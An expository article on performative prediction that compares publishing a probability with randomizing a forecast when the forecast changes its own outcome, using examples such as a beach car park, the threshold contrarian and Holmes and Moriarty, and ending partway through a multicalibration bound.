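# Randomizing a forecast versus publishing a probability when the forecast changes the outcome

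## When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

Some forecasts change the events they are about. If a traffic service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and fill it, so the forecast is self-defeating. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, frightened depositors may start one, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. Researchers call a prediction's influence on its own target *performativity*. Economists, pollsters and epidemiologists regularly face this problem, but astronomers don't, because predicting the moon's position doesn't change it.

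A forecaster who can work out how people will react to a forecast may be able to publish a figure that is right once they have reacted. Whether such a figure exists depends on how the reaction varies with the figure published. In 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that would make the forecast wrong. Even if a forecast does set off economic activity, it does not follow that the forecast will be wrong.

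### Reaction functions and self-consistent reports

The *report* is whatever the forecaster publishes, which may be a yes or a no, a number, or a probability. The *reaction function* r gives the chance r(m) that the event happens after the forecaster publishes report m.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe drivers leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation system predicts that a small cross-country road will be faster, many drivers take it, and it clogs. Suppose that the system instead publishes a probability p that the small road will jam. Suppose also (the figures are only illustrative) that the chance of a jam is 90% after a published 0%, and that every ten points added to the published figure put off enough drivers to lower the chance by five points. Then

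r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

If the operators publish 90%, the chance of a jam falls to 45%. If they correct the figure to 45%, more drivers risk the small road and the chance rises to 67.5%. Publishing 67.5% lowers it to about 56%. Each corrected figure is half as far from 60% as the one before, and 60% itself needs no correction, because r(0.6) = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A report that is still correct after people have reacted to it is a *self-consistent report*, or a *fixed point* of r. For a probability, the condition is r(p) = p.

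Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the practical reason for wanting a published probability that matches the chance that follows it. They consider both human experts and "oracle" AI systems, which would only answer questions. If nothing limits the gap between the two numbers, the true chance could be far above or far below the published one, and a reader can conclude nothing from the report. Drivers who knew the reaction function could not solve this by translating a published 90% into 45%, because they would then be reacting to 45%, and the function would no longer describe them.

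### The result of 1954

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers act on the price they expect. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which lead some voters to switch to the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) and others to the predicted loser (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which can't affect the outcome because the forecaster keeps them secret. They asked when a public prediction can come true even though it affects the outcome.

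Both papers give the same sufficient condition. At least one public prediction is self-consistent if the predicted quantity stays within a bounded range and the outcome is a continuous function of the prediction. "Continuous" means that the function has no jumps, so a small enough change in the prediction makes only a small change in the outcome.

For a single probability, the proof needs only a drawing. The published probability p runs along the bottom of a square from 0 to 1, and the resulting chance r(p) runs up the side, also from 0 to 1. The chance equals the report on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a report is self-consistent where the graph of r meets that diagonal. The graph starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of that edge. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because the diagonal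 ends at the top. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it in their account of Simon's argument, a pencil that stays inside the square cannot join the two edges without touching the diagonal or being lifted off the paper.

Let g(p) = r(p) − p. Since r(0) ≥ 0 and r(1) ≤ 1, we have g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. If r is continuous, then so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem there is some p in [0, 1] where g(p) = 0, which means r(p) = p. When the forecast covers several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the corresponding result.

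In the drawing, a continuous graph that only falls, like the one for the small road, crosses the rising diagonal exactly once, so there is exactly one self-consistent report. A public that tends to act against the forecast therefore doesn't in itself prevent a self-consistent report, and may even make one easier to find. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) reaches a similar view using a model with "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (drivers avoiding traffic), and "trackers", who do the same (depositors in a bank run). He finds that correct public predictions are largely confined to groups with a significant share of hermits.

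A graph that rises can meet the diagonal several times. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a bank run, where the reaction function is

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the newspaper would be equally correct if it published 10%, 60% or 90%. It therefore can't use correctness alone to choose between a forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive and one that leaves it likely to fail.

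The theorem also doesn't show how to find the fixed point, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Palacio-Vera points out how much the forecaster would have to know, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the small-road example, if only half the drivers believe the published figure, the reaction is half as strong, so r(p) becomes 0.9 − 0.25p and the self-consistent report rises from 60% to 72%. Operators who assumed full belief would publish 60%, and the chance of a jam would be 75%. Grunberg and Modigliani's condition can also fail in economic models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

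Most later criticism targeted the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the view that social reactions are rarely continuous, so the 1954 result hardly ever applies. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices."

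Barrow is right that a single vote or a single driver's turn is all or nothing, but this seems to matter less for large crowds. If a hundred thousand drivers each have their own level of risk at which they give up on the small road, a slightly higher published figure makes slightly more of them avoid it, and the graph of r is close enough to continuous for some report to be very nearly correct. The objection applies fully when the report has only two possible values, or when the outcome depends on one decision or on many people who share the same threshold.

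### Two contrarians

A *contrarian* is any person, crowd or mechanism that makes the event less likely when it is forecast to be likely, and more likely when it is forecast to be unlikely. The drivers above are mild contrarians, so the forecaster can still make a self-consistent report. In two extreme cases, no self-consistent report exists.

The *yes-or-no contrarian* faces a forecaster who must answer yes or no, and makes the event happen exactly when the answer is "no":

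r(yes) = 0, r(no) = 1.

A forecast can make itself false without involving anyone's psychology. An electrician could wire a lamp to the forecaster's keyboard so that the "no" key switches it on and the "yes" key keeps it off, and then ask whether the lamp will light. Even if the forecaster knows the wiring perfectly, either answer will be false once given, and there is no intermediate answer to publish.

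Allowing probabilities looks like the obvious cure, since it fills in the gap between yes and no. The *threshold contrarian* shows that it may not be enough. Here the report is a probability p, and the event happens exactly when p is below one half:

r(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and r(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give almost the same example, using Covid-19. A forecaster publishes the probability of many infections. If it is above one half, the authorities impose social distancing and infections stay few; otherwise they do nothing and infections are many. (The rule above groups a forecast of exactly one half with the higher forecasts instead, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A forecast of 80% therefore guarantees few infections, and a forecast of 20% guarantees many.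 Some writers call this the prophet's dilemma.

In the drawing, the graph of the threshold contrarian runs along the top of the square from the left edge to the middle, then drops straight to the bottom and runs along it to the right edge. It never touches the diagonal because it jumps from above it to below it. If the report is below 50%, the chance is 100% and the report is more than fifty points too low. If the report is 50% or higher, the chance is 0% and the report is at least fifty points too high. The forecaster does best by publishing exactly 50%, which is still wrong by fifty points. If the authorities' response were very steep but had no jump, the graph would have to cross the diagonal somewhere, though a forecaster might not be able to hit the crossing precisely enough to use it.

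### Calibration

One day's weather can show whether a forecast of "rain" was right, but it can't confirm or refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, so people usually check probability forecasts by looking at many of them together. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which he gives a probability of 30% occur, and likewise for every other probability he uses.

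Suppose that over a year a weather forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain on 200 days and an 80% chance on 50 days. The forecaster was calibrated if rain fell on 60 of the 200 days (30%) and 40 of the 50 (80%). If rain fell on 90 of the 200 days (45%), the 30% forecasts were too low, and the forecaster was not calibrated even if rain fell on exactly 40 of the 50 days.

Calibration is a low standard. Dawid observed that a forecaster can meet it by forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every day. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on comparing forecasters, gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and no even day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

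Even this modest standard is hard to meet against a contrarian. If the reaction function r stays the same, the event follows report p on a fraction r(p) of occasions in the long run, so the forecaster is calibrated only if every report in regular use is a fixed point. Against the threshold contrarian, a forecaster who always publishes 30% will see the event every time, and one who always publishes 70% will never see it. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985), a one-page reply to Dawid, used this kind of reaction. Dawid had proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent (they obey the laws of probability) must be certain of being calibrated. In Oakes's example, the chance of rain is a function of that forecaster's stated probability, and the function has no fixed point. Among the days with any given forecast, the share of rainy days then settles at a figure different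 from the forecast, so the forecaster's certainty is misplaced.

### Ways out

As one remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose *conditional* forecasts, such as many infections if the authorities do nothing and few if they impose distancing. In their example, both predictions are correct whatever the authorities do, because the forecast affects infections only through the choice between those two policies. But the forecaster no longer tells people whether there will be many infections, which is often what they want to know. For those people there are two other remedies, which are easy to confuse because both involve probabilities.

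One approach is to draw a definite report at random, with odds the forecaster chooses, and let people react to the report drawn. The other is to publish a probability as the forecast itself and let people react to that number. Does each approach make each report match the outcomes that follow it, or does it only make forecasts match outcomes when all the reports are pooled?

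## Two remedies and what the public sees in each

Take an invented case in which a forecaster is usually wrong whichever answer it gives. A town council runs a small car park beside a popular beach, and each morning it posts "yes" or "no" on its website to tell people whether the car park will be full by noon. After a "yes", so many people go elsewhere that the car park fills on only 20% of days. After a "no", it fills on 70% of days. In symbols,

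r(yes) = 0.2, r(no) = 0.7.

These visitors contradict the forecast less consistently than the lamp wired to the forecaster's keyboard does, but a "yes" forecast is still wrong four times out of five, and a "no" forecast is wrong seven times out of ten.

Suppose the council lets a random device choose which word to post, and sets it so that "yes" comes up with odds w, say 40%. These odds are a property of the device, and we call them the *lottery*. The single word it produces each morning is the *draw*. Both differ from p, the probability that the car park will fill, which is about cars. The council could truthfully say "there is a 40% chance that we will post 'yes' tomorrow" even if it knew that a festival would fill the car park whatever it posted.

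### What people can react to

People can react only to what they see, so the effect of a random draw depends on how much of it the forecaster publishes. There are four main protocols.

| Protocol | What the council posts | What people can react to |
|---|---|---|
| Draw only | "Yes" | The word |
| Lottery only | "Our device has a 40% chance of giving 'yes'" (the council keeps the word sealed until evening) | The odds w |
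| Draw and lottery | "Yes. Our device had a 40% chance of giving this answer" | The word, the odds, or the two together |
| Published probability | "There is a 40% chance that the car park will be full" (the council draws nothing) | The probability p |

If the council posts only the word it draws, the odds affect the car park only through how often each word appears. Perdomo uses a model of this kind, in which a forecaster samples a forecast and the outcome depends on the forecast revealed. A regular visitor could still roughly estimate the odds by counting the notices over a summer.

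Tax audits are an everyday case of publishing only the lottery. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) point out in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that tax authorities audit at random and would like taxpayers to know it. The odds of an audit can discourage cheating, but people filing returns don't know whether the authorities will pick theirs.

When the council publishes both, r(yes) and r(no) may no longer be enough to describe the public, because people may treat a "yes" differently once they know that a device chose it. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) gives an example. A judgmental acquaintance offers you a large cookie and a small one. He will think you greedy if you take the large one and falsely modest if you take the small one, but he may think better of you if he sees you toss a coin first, even if you end up with the same cookie. Similarly, if 20% follows a "yes"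 that visitors take for the council's considered opinion, a different figure may follow a "yes" that they know came from a device.

The lottery alone and the published probability are the easiest protocols to confuse, because both can show the public "40%". In the lottery the figure describes the device's odds, while the published probability is the chance that the car park fills. An inspector could check the device's odds in one morning by opening it up, but would need a long record of whether the car park filled to check the published probability. If the car park never filled all summer, the council's statement about its device would still be true, but its forecast of a 40% chance would be badly wrong.

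People may still behave the same way after either notice. A hurried visitor who sees "40%" may not read the rest of the sentence. A careful one may know that the council sets its device's odds to match how often the car park fills, and so may infer the chance that it will be full. In both cases the sealed word doesn't affect what the visitor does, so the council could discard it unread.

### One example through both remedies

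Suppose that the council publishes only the draw. If "yes" comes up with odds w, the car park fills on a fraction

0.2w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.5w

of all days. For "yes" to come up as often as the car park fills, the council needs w = 0.7 − 0.5w. This gives 1.5w = 0.7, so w = 7/15, or about 46.7%. (For a yes-or-no forecast, some such w exists whatever the two rates are.)

Over 1,500 mornings, the council would post "yes" about 700 times and "no" about 800 times. The car park would fill on 140 of the "yes" days (20%) and 560 of the "no" days (70%). The total of 700 full days would match the number of "yes" notices, but the council would have posted "no" on most of those days. The notice would be right on the 140 "yes" days when the car park filled and the 240 "no" days when it didn't, which is 380 days out of 1,500, or about 25%. Posting "no" every day would be right slightly more often, 30%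 of the time. A visitor who assumed the opposite of every notice would be right on about 75% of days, at least until everyone else did the same.

This lottery achieves *average consistency*, which means that forecasts and outcomes agree when all the reports are pooled. It doesn't achieve *report-by-report consistency*, which requires each report the forecaster uses to match the outcomes that follow it.

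Now suppose that the council scraps the device and posts a probability p, and that the public reacts according to

r(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p.

A self-consistent report must satisfy p = 0.7 − 0.5p. This is the equation that gave the lottery's odds, with p in place of w, so the answer is again 46.7%. The council posts this figure on all 1,500 mornings, and the car park fills on about 700 of them. The totals are the same as before, but now anyone who reads the report on a particular morning learns the actual chance that the car park will be full.

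Both equations describe straight lines, but only the lottery's has to, because mixing two rates in changing proportions always gives a straight line. The straight line for the published probability is an assumption about how people react, and a real audience may react quite differently.

The formula treats a published 100% like a "yes" and a published 0% like a "no". But many people would take "yes" to mean something weaker than certainty, so a notice of "100%" might keep far more of them away than a "yes" would.

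The formula also assumes that each extra percentage point on the notice has the same effect. This could be roughly true if beachgoers, like the drivers considering the small road, each have their own limit. The assumption would hold if those limits were spread evenly between 0% and 100% and each person who stayed away lowered the chance of a full car park by the same amount.

But suppose that visitors mostly ignore low figures and respond strongly to high ones, so that r(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p². A published 46.7% would then be too low, because the car park would fill on about 59% of days, and the self-consistent report would be about 55%. Or suppose that everyone gives up once the published probability reaches one half, so that the chance of the car park filling drops from 70% to 20% at that point. Then no published probability is self-consistent, as with the threshold contrarian. Real decisions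 sometimes depend on a threshold like this. Perdomo mentions school counselors, who often decide which students get extra attention by checking whether a predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold.

None of this would affect a council that posted only the word, since its visitors never see a percentage. To set the odds of its device, it needs only two rates, which it can learn by posting each word for a few weeks. A council that publishes a probability needs to know how people react to the particular figure it will publish, which it may never have tried.

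### When the draw is itself a probability

So far the device has chosen between "yes" and "no", but a forecaster can also choose a probability at random. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain with probability 1/3 and a 50% chance with probability 2/3. Someone who hears "70%" on the radio is hearing a randomly chosen number, but it sounds the same as a probability published by a forecaster who doesn't randomize.

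Suppose the council chose its forecast at random each morning, posting 70% on a third of mornings and 50% on the rest. Its average forecast would be about 56.7%. If the car park filled on 50% of the days when it posted 70%, and on 60% of the days when it posted 50%, the average outcome would also be about 56.7%, even though the 70% forecast was twenty points too high and the 50% forecast was ten points too low. A forecaster who gives probabilities could therefore be using either remedy, and to tell which, one has to ask whether the forecast was drawn at random.

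The errors can also be tiny. Perdomo gives a reaction function in which the chance of the event is one percentage point above the report for any report up to 50%, and one point below it for any higher report, so no report is self-consistent. Suppose a forecaster publishes 50% half the time and 60% the other half. The event then happens 51% of the time after a report of 50% and 59% of the time after a report of 60%. Forecasts and outcomes both average 55%, and each report is off by only one point. Few people would mind such an error, but the council's "yes" and "no", which are also consistent only on average, are nearly useless to anyone who takes them at face value.

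Two papers on random forecasts may also use different protocols. In Perdomo's model, the outcome can depend on the forecast drawn. Foster and Hart's random forecasts are guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run only if whoever controls the outcome acts without knowing which forecast was drawn, though they may know the probability of each possible forecast.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The idea of randomizing a forecast against a contrarian comes from game theory, and the story behind it comes from Morgenstern's 1928 thesis on economic forecasting. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, has seen him leave and can follow in a special train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get out at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out too, so perhaps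 Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. If both men read a definite forecast of Holmes's station, Moriarty would go there and Holmes would not, so the forecast would be wrong.

Morgenstern later returned to the chase with the mathematician John von Neumann in their book on game theory. Carter (1988) sets out their version in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, a short economics paper. Each man chooses a station without knowing the other's choice. Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes at either station. He scores 0 if he goes to Dover while Holmes gets out at Canterbury, since Holmes is alive but still in England. He scores −50 if he gets out at Canterbury while Holmes reaches Dover and escapes. Holmes wants to keep Moriarty's score as low as possible.

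Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the game with *mixed strategies*, which assign odds to the possible actions and leave the choice to chance. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player chooses each of the three with probability one third. In their solution, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60% and Holmes with probability 40%. Given Moriarty's odds, Holmes can't change Moriarty's average score by choosing one station over the other. If Holmes goes to Dover, the average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40, and if he gets out at Canterbury, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. Given Holmes's odds, Moriarty also averages 40 at either station.

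Von Neumann had already proved that every two-person game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a solution of this kind. In forecasting theory, Foster and Hart rely on his theorem for methods that draw forecasts at random, and on Brouwer's fixed point theorem for deterministic methods.

With these odds, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes escapes to the Continent 16% of the time, and in the remaining 36% he gets out at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, as in Conan Doyle's story. In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern called this triumph somewhat misleading, because the odds favour Moriarty, and Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. Carter objects that they confused the odds before the journey with its outcome, since Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and that Holmes should insist on playing the game out.

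Carter is right that a lottery is not the same as its draw, though 48% is a valid probability until someone draws. If Holmes draws Canterbury, his chance of being caught is 40%, because that is how often Moriarty gets out there. If he draws Dover, it is 60%. The 48% is the average of these two chances, weighted by how often Holmes draws each station, and it no longer applies to him once he sees his draw. Likewise, the car park's overall rate of 46.7% no longer applies to a visitor who has read the word "yes".

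Moriarty may know Holmes's odds, since he can calculate them from the scores, but he must not see the result of the draw. Zollman says an appeal to randomizing works only if opponents can infer that you are randomizing but not the result. A poker player whose face shows when he is bluffing gains nothing by tossing a coin to decide when to bluff.

One could also treat the solution as a published probability. If a newspaper had printed both men's odds, neither could have gained by acting on them, so the forecast could have been correct, but it could also have been wrong. Zollman notes that a player who knows that the others are following their mixed strategies has no positive reason to follow his own. If Moriarty follows his odds, Holmes does equally well at either station, so he could go to Dover every time.

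### Two readings of a mixed strategy

Game theorists disagree about what Holmes's 60% for Canterbury describes. On the older reading, it describes how Holmes chooses, for example by spinning a wheel with Canterbury on 60% of its rim. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call this the traditional view and note that it requires the players to know each other's odds but not each other's draws. On the newer reading, Holmes chooses a station for his own reasons, without randomizing, and the 60% is the probability Moriarty assigns to his choosing Canterbury. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, takes this view, in which each player picks a definite action and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about it.

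Zollman explains an account by the economist John Harsanyi in which this uncertainty comes from small preferences that each player has and the other can't see. Holmes might be slightly fonder of Canterbury on some days than on others. He always knows which station he prefers, but his choice looks random to Moriarty, who can't see his mood. Zollman also describes a 1949 result by Bellman and Blackwell, who showed that in a simple form of poker a player can bluff at the right rate without tossing a coin, by basing the choice on the hidden card. The council could similarly choose its word by the last digits of the previous day's takings. As long as nobody else knew the rule, visitors could predict the word no better than if a device had chosen it.

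Osborne and Rubinstein criticize both readings. They think that people who randomize on purpose usually want to influence others, as the tax authorities do, and that the equilibrium fails to capture this motive. If the odds are only beliefs, the theory predicts little about what anyone will do. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson (2004) combine the two views by supposing that each player thinks the opponent may have found out his own mixed strategy. The odds then reflect both deliberate randomizing and the opponent's doubt about which odds the player is using.

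For forecasts, the older reading fits the lottery, whose odds the forecaster sets, and the newer one is closer to a published probability, which tells people what to expect. The two are easy to confuse in the story of the chase, because Holmes's draw is also the event Moriarty wants to predict. If Canterbury takes up 60% of the wheel, 60% is also the correct probability that Holmes will get out there. At the beach, the council draws a word, but the event being forecast is a full car park. The odds w give the probability of the word, and they match the probability of a full car park only if the council has set them to do so, and even then only for someone who hasn't yet seen the word.

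## Drawing one report at random

When people see only the report drawn, they react as they would have if the forecaster had picked it deliberately, so the chance of the event after report m is r(m) either way. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes a setting of this kind, in which a school's early-warning system estimates each student's chance of graduating. The estimate can change whether a student graduates but not her earlier test scores. Her chance of graduating depends only on her record and the estimate issued, not on how the system arrived at it.

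It follows that a lottery can't make any single report truer. If the forecaster draws report m with odds w(m), the average size of the error is

Σ w(m) |r(m) − m|.

A lottery's average error is a weighted average of the errors of the separate reports, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Against the threshold contrarian, every report is wrong by at least fifty points, so every lottery is too, on average. The same reasoning applies to the share of yes-or-no forecasts that come true. The town council is right on 20% of its "yes" days and 30% of its "no" days, so choosing between the two forecasts at random can't make it right more than 30% of the time.

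A lottery can, however, set errors in opposite directions against each other. The formula above counts a forecast that is fifty points too high and another that is fifty points too low as two errors of fifty points. Without the bars, the two errors cancel, and the condition for average consistency is

Σ w(m) (r(m) − m) = 0.

A forecaster can meet this condition by choosing the odds, even if no single report satisfies r(m) = m.

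### Matching the proportions

Take first the case where the reports are themselves the possible outcomes, such as "yes" and "no", or the names of candidates. Let P(i, j) be the chance that outcome j follows report i. If the forecaster draws each report i with odds w(i), forecasts and outcomes occur in the same proportions when

w(j) = Σ w(i) P(i, j) for every outcome j,

where the sum runs over all reports i. Mathematicians call such a w a *stationary distribution* of the chain that leads from reports to outcomes.

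Suppose the forecaster faces the yes-or-no contrarian and draws "yes" with probability w. The event then happens with probability 1 − w, so the proportions of "yes" forecasts and of events match when w = 1/2, which makes the lottery a fair coin. Over a thousand rounds, the forecaster says "yes" about 500 times and the event happens about 500 times, but never in the same rounds, so every forecast is false. A forecaster who always said "no" would also be wrong every time, but anyone could see the mistake from the totals, since the event would happen a thousand times without a single "yes".

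An election with three candidates works the same way. Suppose naming A as the winner elects B, naming B elects C, and naming C elects A. The stationary condition requires w(B) = w(A), w(C) = w(B) and w(A) = w(C), so the forecaster names each candidate a third of the time. Each candidate also wins a third of the time, but the forecaster never names the winner.

The odds need not be equal. Suppose that after the forecaster names C, A wins only half the time and C wins the other half. Then w(A) = w(C)/2 and w(B) = w(A), which gives 25% each for A and B and 50% for C. The forecaster is now right half the time when C is drawn, or 25% of the time overall. A forecaster who always named C would be right 50% of the time, but A would win the other half of the elections without ever being named.

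If there are finitely many reports, a stationary lottery exists whatever the chances P(i, j) are. To see why, suppose a forecaster starts with any report and then always announces the previous outcome. Over T rounds, the forecasts are the opening report followed by the first T − 1 outcomes. The outcomes are the same list with the opening report removed and the T-th outcome added. For each candidate, the number of forecasts and the number of wins therefore differ by at most one, and the proportions differ by at most 1/T.

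Let w_T(i) be the probability that report i comes up in a round picked at random from these T rounds. The probabilities w_T satisfy the stationary condition with an error of at most 1/T. They may not converge as T grows, but some subsequence does, because w_T is a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The limit of that subsequence satisfies the condition exactly. The proof doesn't assume that reactions are continuous, because the forecaster can change the probabilities gradually even when the reports can't change gradually.

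Perdomo and Recht (2025) derive the same rule in a different way in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*. They choose each yes-or-no forecast to correct the error accumulated so far, which keeps the average forecast close to the average outcome. The resulting method repeats the last outcome. After T forecasts, the two averages differ by at most 1/T for any sequence of outcomes, and no method can guarantee less than half that difference. A forecaster can therefore match the totals without knowing anything about the event or the public, so a reader can learn very little from a match.

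The forecaster doesn't need to randomize against the yes-or-no contrarian. Repeating the last outcome produces the reports "no", "yes", "no", "yes", and the totals never differ by more than one. Only the proportions of the reports matter as long as people react to each report the same way every time, but unpredictability matters once they can act on a guess about the next report.

### Two probabilities are enough

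When the report is a probability, the forecaster has a continuous range of reports but still only two outcomes, so the comparison has to be between averages. Let

d(p) = r(p) − p

be the gap between the chance that follows a report and the report itself. A positive gap means that the report is too low, and a negative gap means that it is too high. As in the proof of the 1954 result, d(0) ≥ 0 and d(1) ≤ 0.

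If either of these gaps is zero, the forecaster can publish that report and it will be correct. Otherwise d(0) is positive and d(1) is negative. Suppose the forecaster publishes 1 with odds λ and 0 with odds 1 − λ. The average gap is

(1 − λ) d(0) + λ d(1),

which is zero when

λ = d(0) / (d(0) − d(1)).

The denominator is larger than the numerator and both are positive, so λ lies between 0 and 1 and the forecaster can always use it as a probability. λ depends only on the reactions to 0% and 100%, so r can behave in any way between them, including having any number of jumps. For the threshold contrarian, d(0) = 1 and d(1) = −1, so λ is one half. If beachgoers treat "100%" like "yes" and "0%" like "no", then d(0) = 0.7 and d(1) = −0.8, so λ is 7/15, the same probability the council used for its device.

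Mixing 0% and 100% is crude, since a reader would take either figure as a certainty. But the same calculation works for any two reports a and b with d(a) > 0 and d(b) < 0, if the forecaster publishes b with probability d(a)/(d(a) − d(b)) and a otherwise. On a grid such as 0%, 1%, 2%, ..., 100%, the forecaster can always find either a self-consistent report or two such reports next to each other. Let b be the lowest grid point where the gap is zero or negative. There must be one, because d(1) ≤ 0. If d(b) is zero, b is self-consistent. If d(b) is negative, then b isn't 0%, and the gap at the grid point just below it is positive, so the forecaster can randomize between those two neighbours. This holds however fine the grid is.

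Against the threshold contrarian, the neighbours are 49% and 50%. The event always happens after a forecast of 49%, so the gap is 0.51, and never happens after 50%, so the gap is −0.50. The forecaster should publish 50% with probability 0.51/1.01, or about 50.5%. The average forecast and the frequency of the event are then both about 49.5%, so the forecaster looks well calibrated to someone who treats 49% and 50% as "roughly 50%". But anyone who distinguishes the two forecasts can predict the event perfectly.

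Foster and Hart use the same two-neighbour mixture for a forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function. For every grid point, they keep a running count of how many more rainy days followed that forecast than it implied. If no count is zero, they find two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with too many rainy days and the higher with too few, and draw one, with each forecast's probability inversely proportional to the size of its count. Past errors take the place of d(p), but the guarantee holds only if whoever controls the rain decides before seeing the draw.

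When people see the draw but react to it consistently, the forecaster can find the neighbours by experiment. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, ask how few forecasting models an institution has to put into use before it has a good mixture. This matters to a platform that collects plenty of data but can launch only a few dozen models a year. Their method repeatedly narrows the range of models still worth trying. For a single probability, this kind of search repeatedly halves an interval. The forecaster publishes 50% for a while, moves to 75% if the event happens more often than that and to 25% if it happens less often, and so on. After ten figures, the forecaster has a report that is too low and one that is too high, within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. Each figure has to stay published long enough for the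 forecaster to tell whether it is too low or too high.

### Grades of consistency

"The forecasts match the outcomes" can therefore mean several things.

| Grade | What must match | When some lottery achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Report by report | Each report used, and the outcomes that follow it | Only if a self-consistent report exists |
| After pooling neighbours | Reports that are close together, and the outcomes that follow them as a group | Always, to any accuracy, with two neighbours on a fine enough grid |
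| In distribution | How often the forecaster names each outcome, and how often it happens | Always, if the reports are a finite list of possible outcomes |
| On average | The average forecast, and the average outcome | Always |

Agreement in distribution and agreement on average are the same for yes-or-no forecasts but can differ for other quantities. If a 100-space car park is empty on half the days and full on the rest, a forecast of 50 cars every day is right on average, but the car park never holds 50 cars. When the forecast is which of three candidates will win, an average has no meaning, and only the proportions can match.

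If an auditor sorts forecasts into those from 40% up to 50% and those from 50% up to 60%, then 49% and 50% fall into different groups, and the errors the threshold contrarian causes show up in both. In smooth calibration, Foster and Hart avoid these sharp boundaries by letting each forecast count partly towards several overlapping groups, with a share that shrinks smoothly as the forecast moves away from the centre of the group. A 49% forecast and a 50% forecast then count almost equally towards every group, so their errors nearly cancel in each.

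### Tests on forecast errors

Perdomo covers most of these grades with one definition. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case, such as a student's test scores, and let f be a rule that assigns to each x a lottery over probabilities. The forecaster draws p from f(x) and publishes it. The outcome y is then 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, with a chance that may depend in any way on x and p. A *test* c is a function that gives each forecast error a weight c(x, p). The rule f is *performatively multicalibrated* for a collection C of tests, within a tolerance ε, if

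|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C,

where E is the average over cases, draws and outcomes.

How strict this condition is depends on the tests. If the only test is c = 1, every error counts equally, and the condition is average consistency. A council could add a test that equals 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays, which would require its forecasts to be right on average for weekends too. A test that equals 1 when p is exactly 50% and 0 otherwise isolates the days with that report. If the tests include every bounded function, an ε of zero means report-by-report consistency.

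Perdomo equates the test c = 1 with the guarantee that Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, studied in 1954. This is right for a forecaster who publishes a single figure, because a single report's average error is zero only if the report is self-consistent. The test is much weaker for a forecaster who draws a report at random, as the contrarian and the fair coin show.

The tolerance can also hide a rare mistake. For a test that isolates one report, the average is the gap at that report multiplied by how often the forecaster uses it. With ε = 0.01, a report used on 2% of days can be off by 50 percentage points and still pass the test.

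Perdomo then shows how to find such a rule without knowing how people react. The forecaster uses an online algorithm, which makes forecasts one at a time and adjusts to its mistakes. For every test in C, the algorithm must keep the total weighted error over T rounds below a bound R(T) that grows more slowly than T, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. The forecaster runs the algorithm on n real cases, publishing each forecast and recording the outcome, which produces n successive forecasting rules. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of the n rules with equal probability and publishes its forecast.

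If every test takes values between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the finished rule satisfies

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ R(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

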